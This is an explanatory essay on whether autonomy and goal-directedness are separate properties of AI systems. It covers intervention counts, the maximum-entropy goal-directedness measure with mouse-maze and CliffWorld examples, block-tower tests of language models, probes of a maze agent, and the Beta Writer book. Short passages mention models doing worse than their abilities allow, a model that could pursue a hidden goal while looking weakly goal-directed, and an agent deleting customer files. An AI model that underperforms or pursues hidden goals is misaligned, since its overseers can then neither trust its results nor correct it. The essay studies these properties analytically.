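# Autonomy and goal-directedness as separate properties of AI systems

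## What the two properties are and what it would mean for them to be independent

Researchers use autonomy and goal-directedness to describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Autonomy is how rarely a person has to direct, approve or correct a system while it runs. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system's behaviour is best explained as steering the world towards particular states.

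Ordinary software can have a lot of autonomy and little goal-directedness, or the reverse. A scheduled backup job copies files from one disk to another every night. It may run for ten years without anyone looking at it, but it only follows a fixed list of steps, and if someone unplugs the second disk, it fails the same way every night. A chess program picks moves that lead towards checkmate and finds new ones whatever its opponent plays, so it pursues an outcome about as clearly as any machine does. But in a game against a person, it does nothing until that person has moved.

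The systems companies now sell as "AI agents" have both properties. Most consist of a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text) running in a loop with tools that let it act, for instance by sending email or executing code. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions of an AI agent, the oldest from 1995, and finds that every one includes both acting without outside control and pursuing goals. Because the two properties so often occur together, they are easily mistaken for one.

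If the properties are independent, developers could build a system that works unattended for days without pursuing any outcome, or one that pursues an outcome with great skill but only under close supervision. If they are not, reducing a system's supervision may also make it more goal-directed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, so this increase would be an unwelcome side effect.

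### Autonomy as the absence of intervention

An intervention is any human act that starts, permits, redirects, corrects or stops a system during its work. The fewer interventions a system needs, the more autonomous it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, writing about governance, similarly define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They point out that more autonomy can come only from less frequent or weaker oversight.

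Interventions are events, so one can count them. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, give two formulas. For n tasks, let hᵢ be 1 if a supervisor had to step in during task i and 0 if not. The intervention rate is then

(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n,

which is the share of tasks that needed a person at all. The other formula divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps that the system took. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose that one agent needs a single approval in every task of two steps, and another needs a single approval in every task of a thousand steps. Both have an intervention rate of 1, but the short-task agent has 0.5 interventions per step and the long-task agent 0.001.

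Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies this way of thinking to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The company treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment that depends on the model, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. The same model is less autonomous for a user who approves every command than for a user who lets it run. Changing the settings can therefore raise or lower autonomy immediately, without any change to the model.

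High autonomy in this sense does not require much sophistication. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine "heartbeat" checks, in which an agent periodically tests whether a computer system is still healthy, averaged 8.0, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. The ratings are rough, and Anthropic uses them only for comparison, but routine monitoring scored about as high as an activity with an obvious aim.

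### Goal-directedness and the intentional stance

Goals can't be observed directly, as approvals in a supervisor's log can, so goal-directedness needs an indirect test. The usual one comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the machine's electrical state from the input to the printed reply, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. The player could also take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to do this.

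The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player ascribes goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and information (where the pieces stand) to the machine, then works out the most reasonable move given both. The prediction fails where the machine has a weakness the player does not know about, but it is often the only prediction available. Dennett argued that the prediction is the same whether one speaks of the computer's desires or its goal specifications, and he did not claim that it really has beliefs and desires. He added that a person may switch stances at will, using one to play the machine and another to repair it.

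Under this test alone, far too many things count as having goals. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could treat as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that people want it to. The description is coherent, but in Shoham's words it "does not buy us anything", since a mechanical account predicts the switch's behaviour just as well. Ascribing a goal to a system is justified only when it lets us predict the system's behaviour better than we could without it.

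The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, compares a thermostat with an animal seeking food. One can say that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees and wanted 65, but it has only one response to one reading, so there is little for a goal to unify. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. The goal shows what these movements have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. Ascribing the goal of a safe copy to the backup job is no more useful, because it would lead someone to expect, wrongly, that the job will look for another disk when the usual one is missing.

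On this account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and MacDermott and colleagues measure it by how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices from a goal.

### Lists of the dimensions of agency

Philosophers who study artificial agency increasingly ask how a system scores on several scales rather than whether it is an agent. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

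Goal-directedness in this scheme follows Dennett. A system has it when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. A pocket calculator has none because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, while a chess engine has some because attributing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen, can help an observer understand its play. Dung also describes a more demanding level, at which a system represents the value of various outcomes and which actions lead to them, calculates the expected value of each action and takes the best. A system that runs on habit, by contrast, has learned only which actions tend to succeed in which situations, without representing the outcomes that make them successful.

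Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary, which a language model that only returns text lacks. Planning is the ability to make interdependent decisions over a long period, which requires a learned sensitivity to steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung sets a demanding standard for it, under which a system must hold beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

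In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers have tied to agency, and merged those that overlapped, leaving eight. Autonomy and goal-directedness are again separate. The others are reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence (having parts that cooperate), embodiment, flexibility (behaviour that depends on context), learning (behaviour that depends on experience) and temporal coherence (earlier actions that fit with later ones). Reflexivity roughly corresponds to Dung's intentionality, and temporal coherence to his planning. Crook defines goal-directedness almost as Dung does, as behaviour that reliably brings about particular states of affairs across varied contexts.

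Shorter lists also separate the two properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. Agreement among the lists is weak evidence, since the people who write them read one another's work, but it does show that people who try to describe AI systems in detail find that one word isn't enough.

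Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Taken strictly, this means a chess program would become less goal-directed as its opponents learned more about its code. Dung holds instead that the patterns of behaviour are objective and that the intentional stance is how an observer picks them out. Dung's reading is more useful for comparing goal-directedness with autonomy. How often people step in is a matter of record, and it would make little sense to ask whether that varies independently of goal-directedness if goal-directedness depended on who was watching.

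### Running unsupervised and self-starting

The lists each give autonomy its own entry but define it differently. Dung begins with functioning "without intentional intervention by an outside observer", which sounds like the count of interventions, but then tests whether a system can start acting on its own. ChatGPT fails because it acts only after someone prompts it. The software that controls a video game character passes because it keeps acting in its virtual world without a prompt. For a high score, Dung also requires that the system learn about the world and depend less on built-in knowledge. Dung puts supervision under efficacy, where a system scores nothing if a person must carry out its suggestions, a little if it acts while a person watches and corrects it, and a lot if it needs neither help nor monitoring.

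"Autonomy" thus covers two separate things, running unsupervised and self-starting (beginning activity without a prompt or command). Crook describes a neural network that recommends videos on a platform such as YouTube. Once deployed, it runs without supervision, but it acts only in response to users. Crook defines autonomy as "initiating actions without external elicitation" and so gives the recommender a low to moderate score, though it would score near the top if only lack of supervision counted.

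Other authors are divided in the same way. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) defines autonomy as self-starting, and its lowest level is a system that stays inert without direct input. Lassiter and Bent report a different definition by Feng and colleagues, in which autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts independently of user involvement. Its five levels run from the user as operator to the user as observer. Lassiter and Bent's survey covers waiting for prompts in a separate chapter, under goal-directed behaviour, as part of a test of intentionality whose "volition" scale starts at full dependence on prompts. So two people could agree on all the facts about a chatbot but disagree about which of the two properties it lacks.

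The two ideas were already mixed together in 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings published what became the standard list of properties that make a program an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Autonomy meant operating "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and having some control over one's own actions and internal state. Pro-activeness meant both pursuing goals and taking the initiative. The list therefore grouped initiative with goals, while autonomy mainly concerned supervision. Researchers still use this list. *Active Inference* (2026) interprets autonomy as independence of execution and pro-activeness as goal-directedness of action, then argues that these two are not enough for a full concept of agency.

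It makes sense to keep the word autonomy for running without intervention and to give self-starting its own name, partly because the agents now on the market mostly do not start themselves. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that a request, event, command or schedule usually sets them off, after which they can carry out long, complex tasks. If autonomy required self-starting, an agent that codes alone for six hours would count as less autonomous than a video-game character that wanders around a virtual village.

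Another reason is that it is hard to say whether a system starts itself. Nobody prompts the backup job at two in the morning, but a person wrote the schedule, and Ferreira counts a schedule as activation from outside. Interventions are easier to count, and the job had none in the past year. Counting them also makes the chess program easier to classify. It needs a human act before each of its moves when it plays a person, but it can play a thousand games unattended against another program, so the same code can be more or less autonomous depending on its opponent. Neither running unsupervised nor pursuing an outcome requires a system to choose its own goals, though *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes that ability in what it calls "goal-directed autonomy".

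### Three meanings of independence

The claim that autonomy and goal-directedness are independent may be about the concepts, about which systems exist, or about what happens when a developer changes one of the two properties.

The conceptual claim is that neither definition contains the other, so one can describe a system as having either property alone without contradiction. This is almost trivially true with the definitions above, because counting interventions involves no assumption about goals and predicting behaviour from a goal involves no assumption about supervisors. But a definition of autonomy that includes goal formation makes the two properties inseparable. Dung otherwise lets the dimensions vary freely, but holds that autonomy presupposes at least a minimal goal.

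The claim about existing systems is that all four combinations occur in practice:

| | Clearly goal-directed | Hardly goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no interventions | A driverless car on its way to a destination | A nightly backup job |
| A human act before each step | A chess program playing against a person | A pocket calculator |

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) discusses systems similar to the backup job, namely thermostats and software daemons (programs that run in the background and react to changes). Its example of a daemon is a small Unix program that displays an icon when new email arrives. The paper calls such systems autonomous but does not call them agents, because they are not capable of flexible action to meet their design objectives. The thermostat fits the backup job's corner of the table less well than the mail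 program does, because it holds a temperature against disturbance and would count as slightly goal-directed under Dung's wording. Both properties come in degrees, and the table shows only the corners.

The example of a driverless car suggests that the two properties may vary together. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a car as trying to reach a destination while always keeping to safety constraints, and it ties a system's potential degree of autonomy to the set of goals it can pursue. A car that only keeps its lane has less autonomy than one that can also overtake and cross intersections.

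The practical claim is that changing one property of a system leaves the other unchanged. This can be false even if the conceptual claim and the claim about the four combinations are both true. For example, speed and fuel consumption are different concepts, and some fast vehicles burn little fuel while some slow ones burn a lot, but pressing the accelerator in any given car usually raises both. Filling in the table with examples therefore cannot settle the practical question. That requires changing each property in turn within the same system and checking whether the other changes, because more goal-directedness might reduce the need for supervision even if less supervision had no effect on goals.

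In a written scenario, researchers can vary one property and stipulate that the other stays fixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave people scenarios in which an AI system had more or less autonomy while the complexity of its goals stayed the same. Readers can follow such scenarios, which supports the conceptual claim of independence. Developers can't stipulate the properties of a real system. They can easily switch off a coding agent's approval prompts without changing the model, but the agent may then fail where a person's corrections used to keep it on task. Without that person, either the task must be as predictable as copying a disk overnight, or the system must detect and correct its own deviations, and an observer can best predict that kind of behaviour by ascribing a goal to the system. The practical claim of independence is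 therefore worth testing only on systems that remain useful after the change.

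## A mouse in a maze: measuring each property in a toy world

Testing whether a change in supervision also changes goal-directedness requires measuring both autonomy and goal-directedness. Counting interventions measures autonomy. For goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which formalizes the intentional stance as a numerical score.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a very small maze, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese looks goal-directed, and a mouse that moves at random does not. The example is small enough to work out the score for any behavior in between by hand.

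### How the score works

The analyst first chooses which variables count as the system's decisions (here, the mouse's move) and which count as the outcomes it might be pursuing (here, whether it gets the cheese). A utility function then assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favour. In the example, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1.

Next, the analyst needs a prediction of how a system with that goal would behave. Predicting perfect play would be too strict, because one wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible in the maze. For each level they find the policy (the rule, possibly random, that says what a system does in each situation) that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. The randomness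 keeps out assumptions that the goal doesn't justify, such as a habit of turning left. For a single decision, these model policies have the form

m(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where s is what the system observes, U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always choosing the best.

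Finally, the analyst finds the model policy that best predicts the actual behaviour and subtracts what a random guess would have achieved. If π is the system's actual policy, M the set of model policies and kₜ the number of options at decision t, then

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E[ Σₜ ( log m(dₜ | sₜ) − log(1/kₜ) ) ].

E is the average over the behaviour that π produces, and the logarithms are natural. A common way to grade a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. This is 0 if the probability was 1, and becomes more negative as the probability gets lower.

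Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The mouse's average utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model policy with β = log 2 predicts the mouse best because it also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy's average grade is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gets log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A perfect mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a random mouse scores 0.

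Doubling the value of the cheese changes none of these numbers, because β halves to compensate. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but keep the simpler version.

### Adding a person to the maze

There is no supervisor in the original example. The cases in this table extend it and are not results from the paper.

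| Set-up | Human acts per move | Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% mouse, left alone | 0 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 80% mouse, person presses a lever before each move | 1 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Random mouse, left alone for 1,000 trials | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% mouse, person corrects half the wrong moves | 0.1 | 90% | 0.37 |
| Random mouse, person corrects every wrong move | 0.5 | 100% | 0.69 |

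The lever opens a gate that holds the mouse back. A person must now operate it before every move, so the mouse has very little autonomy, but once the gate is open it chooses exactly as before and its score stays at 0.19. The random mouse has complete autonomy for 1,000 trials and scores 0. In this toy world, then, adding or removing the need for permission does not affect goal-directedness, and a system can run unattended indefinitely without being goal-directed.

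Correction is different. The 80% mouse goes wrong in a fifth of its moves. If a person reverses half of those, the mouse reaches the cheese 90% of the time and the score rises to 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.69 = 0.37. That score belongs to the mouse and the person together, and the mouse on its own still scores 0.19. In the last row, the pair scores as high as a perfect mouse although the mouse contributes nothing. Measuring a supervised system without separating out the supervisor's corrections will therefore overestimate how goal-directed the machine is. To keep the 90% success rate after the person leaves, the mouse itself must score 0.37.

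In real software, a user who approves every prompt is pressing a lever, while one who reads each command and refuses bad ones is correcting the agent. If a person blocks half the mouse's wrong moves and lets it choose again each time, the mouse reaches the cheese in 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of trials, and the pair scores 0.34. One kind of intervention can also become more common as the other becomes less common. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without individual approval than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often.

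These calculations assume that the mouse behaves the same whether or not a person is present. If it became careless because a person would fix its mistakes, or careful because a person was watching, its policy would differ between arrangements and would need to be measured separately in each.

MEG adds up over decisions, so the score also depends on how long a system runs. Its maximum for a series of two-way choices is 0.69 times the number of choices. The 80% mouse scores 1.93 over ten trials, more than the 1.39 a perfect mouse scores over two. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer record contains more evidence. But autonomous systems tend to run for longer between human acts, so comparing totals would make autonomy and goal-directedness appear to rise together even if the systems chose equally well.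 Dividing by the number of decisions removes this effect. If the systems also have different numbers of options, one can divide by the maximum score instead, which puts the 80% mouse at 28%.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind also pushes it up one square with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

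In one experiment, the researchers made an agent with a good policy move at random in a fraction ε of its steps. Its MEG score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and stayed below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upwards. The researchers also calculated a version of MEG for cases where the goal is unknown, using a small neural network to find the utility function over the agent's positions that best predicts its behaviour. That score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1, so no goal explained the agent's behaviour once it moved mostly at random.

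A likely reason for the large gap between 2.4 and 26.1 at the same ε is that the actual reward makes a step towards the cliff look almost impossible, and logarithmic scoring punishes a forecast severely when such a step happens. The search can find a utility function that penalizes the cliff less.

The other experiment used only optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

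| Goal squares | Score towards the actual reward | Score towards the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every agent in this table did its task as well as possible, but the score towards the actual reward roughly halved as the goal grew. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The fall isn't steady, since four squares scored slightly higher than three. The score for the best goal found hardly moved, because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. (The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, which would explain why it fell short of 37.8 in the first row.)

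No supervisor took part in either experiment, so autonomy was the same throughout. The score towards the actual reward ranged from nearly 0 to 37.8, depending on how the agent behaved and what goal the analyst assumed it had.

### Why a fixed routine can look fully goal-directed

The score depends heavily on the choice of outcomes, as a simpler case shows. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. No utility function over cheese predicts its moves better than chance, so it scores 0. If the outcome is instead which side the mouse ends up on, a utility function that assigns higher utility to the left predicts every move, and the same mouse scores 0.69.

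One can do this with any deterministic system, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. If a utility function assigns 1 to exactly what the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the system maximises it perfectly and gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own outputs. The backup job from the previous section would get the highest score for the goal of issuing its own list of copy commands. As with the light switch, such a goal adds no predictions to those a record of the behaviour would give. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

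Their solution is to measure goal-directedness only towards things that the system's actions affect, such as its position in the grid, and not towards the actions themselves. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. With either method, the analyst still has to choose which outcomes to consider and how to describe them. If the analyst leaves out the outcome the system is steering towards, the score will be misleadingly low. Using a finer scale than "cheese or no cheese" can also change the result. A low score therefore shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which is weaker than evidence that it is absent.

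Some mathematical results make this problem less serious. A system always scores 0 towards an outcome it cannot affect. If it affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score towards the nearer outcome is at least as high. An agent steering towards an outcome next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards some outcome tomorrow, so analysts can find evidence without looking arbitrarily far ahead.

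The score also covers only the situations in which someone observed the system. If nobody unplugged the disk during the observation, the backup job could score highly for securing a safe copy. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that for later work.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

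Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations of the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse is "collecting black holes" seems to depend on how one models the situation.

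They put more weight on how finely one describes a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want cheese now, or be willing to accept a claim on cheese later. For any goal that fits the behaviour, adding a further condition can produce a different goal that fits equally well. Real goals are rarely defined precisely enough to settle which description is right.

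Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG models a single decision-maker whose surroundings don't reason about it. Methods from game theory can handle several decision-makers, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a particular model of it, not a property the system has by itself.

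Others had already reached similar conclusions. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that observers choose which variables make up a system so that a goal emerges. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue more systematically that whether something is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which variables one uses to decide what causes its actions, what one counts as a meaningful goal, and what one counts as adapting. They add that one can say that even a rock has a goal, such as rolling downhill or convincing everyone that it is a rock.

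Some of these cases are less damaging than they look. With no cheese, MEG is 0 for every mouse, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because none of them is goal-directed at all. With the black hole, both moves have the same result, so the score for the goal of being swallowed is also 0.

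The point about description is harder to answer. Swapping the cheese for bread can show whether the mouse still comes, but each test separates only one pair of goals, and there is always another pair, so no amount of behaviour will single out one exact goal. This supports a narrower conclusion than the title of their paper suggests, though. Goal-directedness depends on the chosen goal just as speed depends on the chosen frame of reference, but people who make the same choice get the same answer. Anyone who scores the 80% mouse towards cheese gets 0.19.

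Calling the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues would, is too strong for most practical purposes. A company that worries about an agent deleting customer files has a good reason to choose "files deleted" as the outcome. To find out whether supervision affects goal-directedness, one can keep the chosen outcomes fixed while changing the supervision. This comparison doesn't require a unique true goal, because it uses the same candidate goal throughout.

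The choice of system boundary matters more for this comparison. In the maze, the mouse and its corrector together scored 0.37, and the mouse alone scored 0.19. Both scores are correct, but they measure different systems. If the boundary changes when the supervisor leaves, part of the difference in scores comes from no longer counting the supervisor as part of the system. The example of the second mouse points to a related weakness in the measure. A supervisor is also a second decision-maker, and the simple version of the measure doesn't cover a system that anticipates what its supervisor will do.

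Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores may be useful tools, but they ask people to state the modelling assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions hold. They propose simulating many interacting agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour arises.

### Allowing for what a system can do

A score of 0.19 also doesn't show why the mouse fails. One mouse might always go where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. Another might smell perfectly but not bother to go to the cheese in some trials. The two mice behave the same way and have the same MEG, though most people would call the first more determined.

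Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

The mouse with the poor nose achieves 0.8, the best it can do. Random movement achieves 0.5, so the mouse's score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The careless mouse also achieves 0.8 but could have achieved 1.0, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that an approach like this could, in theory, handle some of their awkward cases, including a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move.

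Using the formula requires knowing what a system is capable of, which Everitt and colleagues inferred from small subtasks. They gave each of eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers used the errors in these estimates to simulate which blocks a model with those errors would pick, then compared the resulting towers with the ones the model actually built.

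Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, a random action replaced one action in five, and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts appeared among the updates.

Most models did worse than their own abilities allowed. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the others when they also had to plan. The models ranked roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the measure picks up a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did worse than its abilities allowed.

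These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already scored close to the test's maximum. A forum post about the study, *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95% and that even GPT-4 exceeded 70%. The test therefore can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. The post also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. Everitt and colleagues add that the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly would appear weakly goal-directed on the block tasks while pursuing a different goal.

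They expect more goal-directed models to make more autonomous agents. Their experiment didn't test this, because it compared models under the same conditions and did not vary supervision.

### Looking inside a language model agent

Researchers can find out why a system fails by testing it on subtasks or by looking for what it represents internally. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why looking at internal representations matters more for language models than for animals. Observers can be fairly sure that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so they can infer its beliefs from its behavior. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

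Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a maze experiment with this in mind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text picture of a whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities, from open floor to a full maze. For every combination of size and density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten grids.

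The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. The model had the same freedom to act in every grid, so autonomy doesn't explain the decline. The decline alone doesn't show that the model was less goal-directed in mazes than on open floor, because it could equally reflect a harder task.

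Some variants of the grid contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect an association learned in training, since keys in games usually mean progress. This result is awkward for the observer objection, because the goal "reach the goal square" predicts most of the behaviour, but adding a preference for keys predicts it slightly better.

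To reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to predict what is in each square. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions even on the largest grids, but it recovered the walls poorly. The researchers then checked the model's moves against these reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, ranging from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Many of the errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map.

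That figure probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. On an open floor, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. In nearly every condition, the model's moves overall also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess for each position.

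The probes also found traces of plans. Just before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could predict the model's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, probes predicted the next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%), but the map had become less clear.

Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that probes could work at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They concluded that so many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal that those arrangements share no common pattern. But the weights stay fixed while a network runs, and a probe of the network's activity has far more information to use.

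The method in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), one of the targets of this criticism, used activity. Xu and Rivera trained copies of a language model with feedback on every word fragment or on only one or ten random ones, reasoning that sparse feedback resembles a distant reward and so encourages far-sighted behaviour. A classifier that learned to tell the copies apart on one set of mathematics problems could still do so on another. This shows that the training method can be detected, but is far from showing that the copies trained with sparse feedback had goals.

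Similarly, being able to read a map from the model's activity in the grid-world study doesn't prove that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was elsewhere. Doing this at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not affect the moves. The moves were affected only when they changed all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests that intervene on a system, to distinguish mechanisms that store and stabilise a goal from behaviour that only looks as if it came from such mechanisms.

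## Programs that write science books and articles from papers

Programs that turn published papers into books and articles are the clearest practical example of high autonomy with little goal-directedness. The random mouse in the maze could also run 1,000 trials without help, but it accomplished nothing, whereas people read what these programs write. The newest programs fit the description less well than the first did in 2019 because they check and repair their own drafts.

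### Beta Writer and the battery book

In April 2019 Springer Nature released *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, a 247-page summary of recent research. The author on the cover, Beta Writer, is a program that the computational linguist Christian Chiarcos and colleagues developed at Goethe University Frankfurt. *A new type of writer* (Schwenkenbecher, 2020) describes how it worked.

Battery experts supplied keywords, and the team used them to filter Springer Nature's own publications, which left 1,086 papers. Beta Writer measured how similar the papers were, grouped the most similar into a tree and dropped those that resembled little else. The branches became four chapters with their sections and subsections. The program then picked the most representative papers from each group, so the book summarises only about 150, as Toronto Metropolitan University's library blog explains. Beta Writer also produced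 the headings, including the title of the fourth chapter, "Models, SOC, Maximum, Time, Cell, Data, Parameters", which Physics Today's *Here come the robot authors* (2019) highlights.

To write the text, the program found the most important sentences in each paper and reworded them by deleting some parts, replacing others and changing the order. TechCrunch illustrates the difficulty with a sentence that begins "Therefore, it produces" and ends by mentioning the researchers' earlier paper. To reuse such a sentence, the program has to replace "it" with the right noun and drop both the "therefore" and the aside. Each reworded sentence kept a reference to its source. A last step compiled the bibliography and restored the chemical formulae, which the team had replaced with placeholders so that the language tools could process the text.

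The result is intelligible but disconnected. Axios' *An AI-written science book* reports that many sections are a single paragraph about a single paper. It quotes the computer scientist Kristian Hammond as saying that there was still no prospect of a system that could combine the ideas in several texts.

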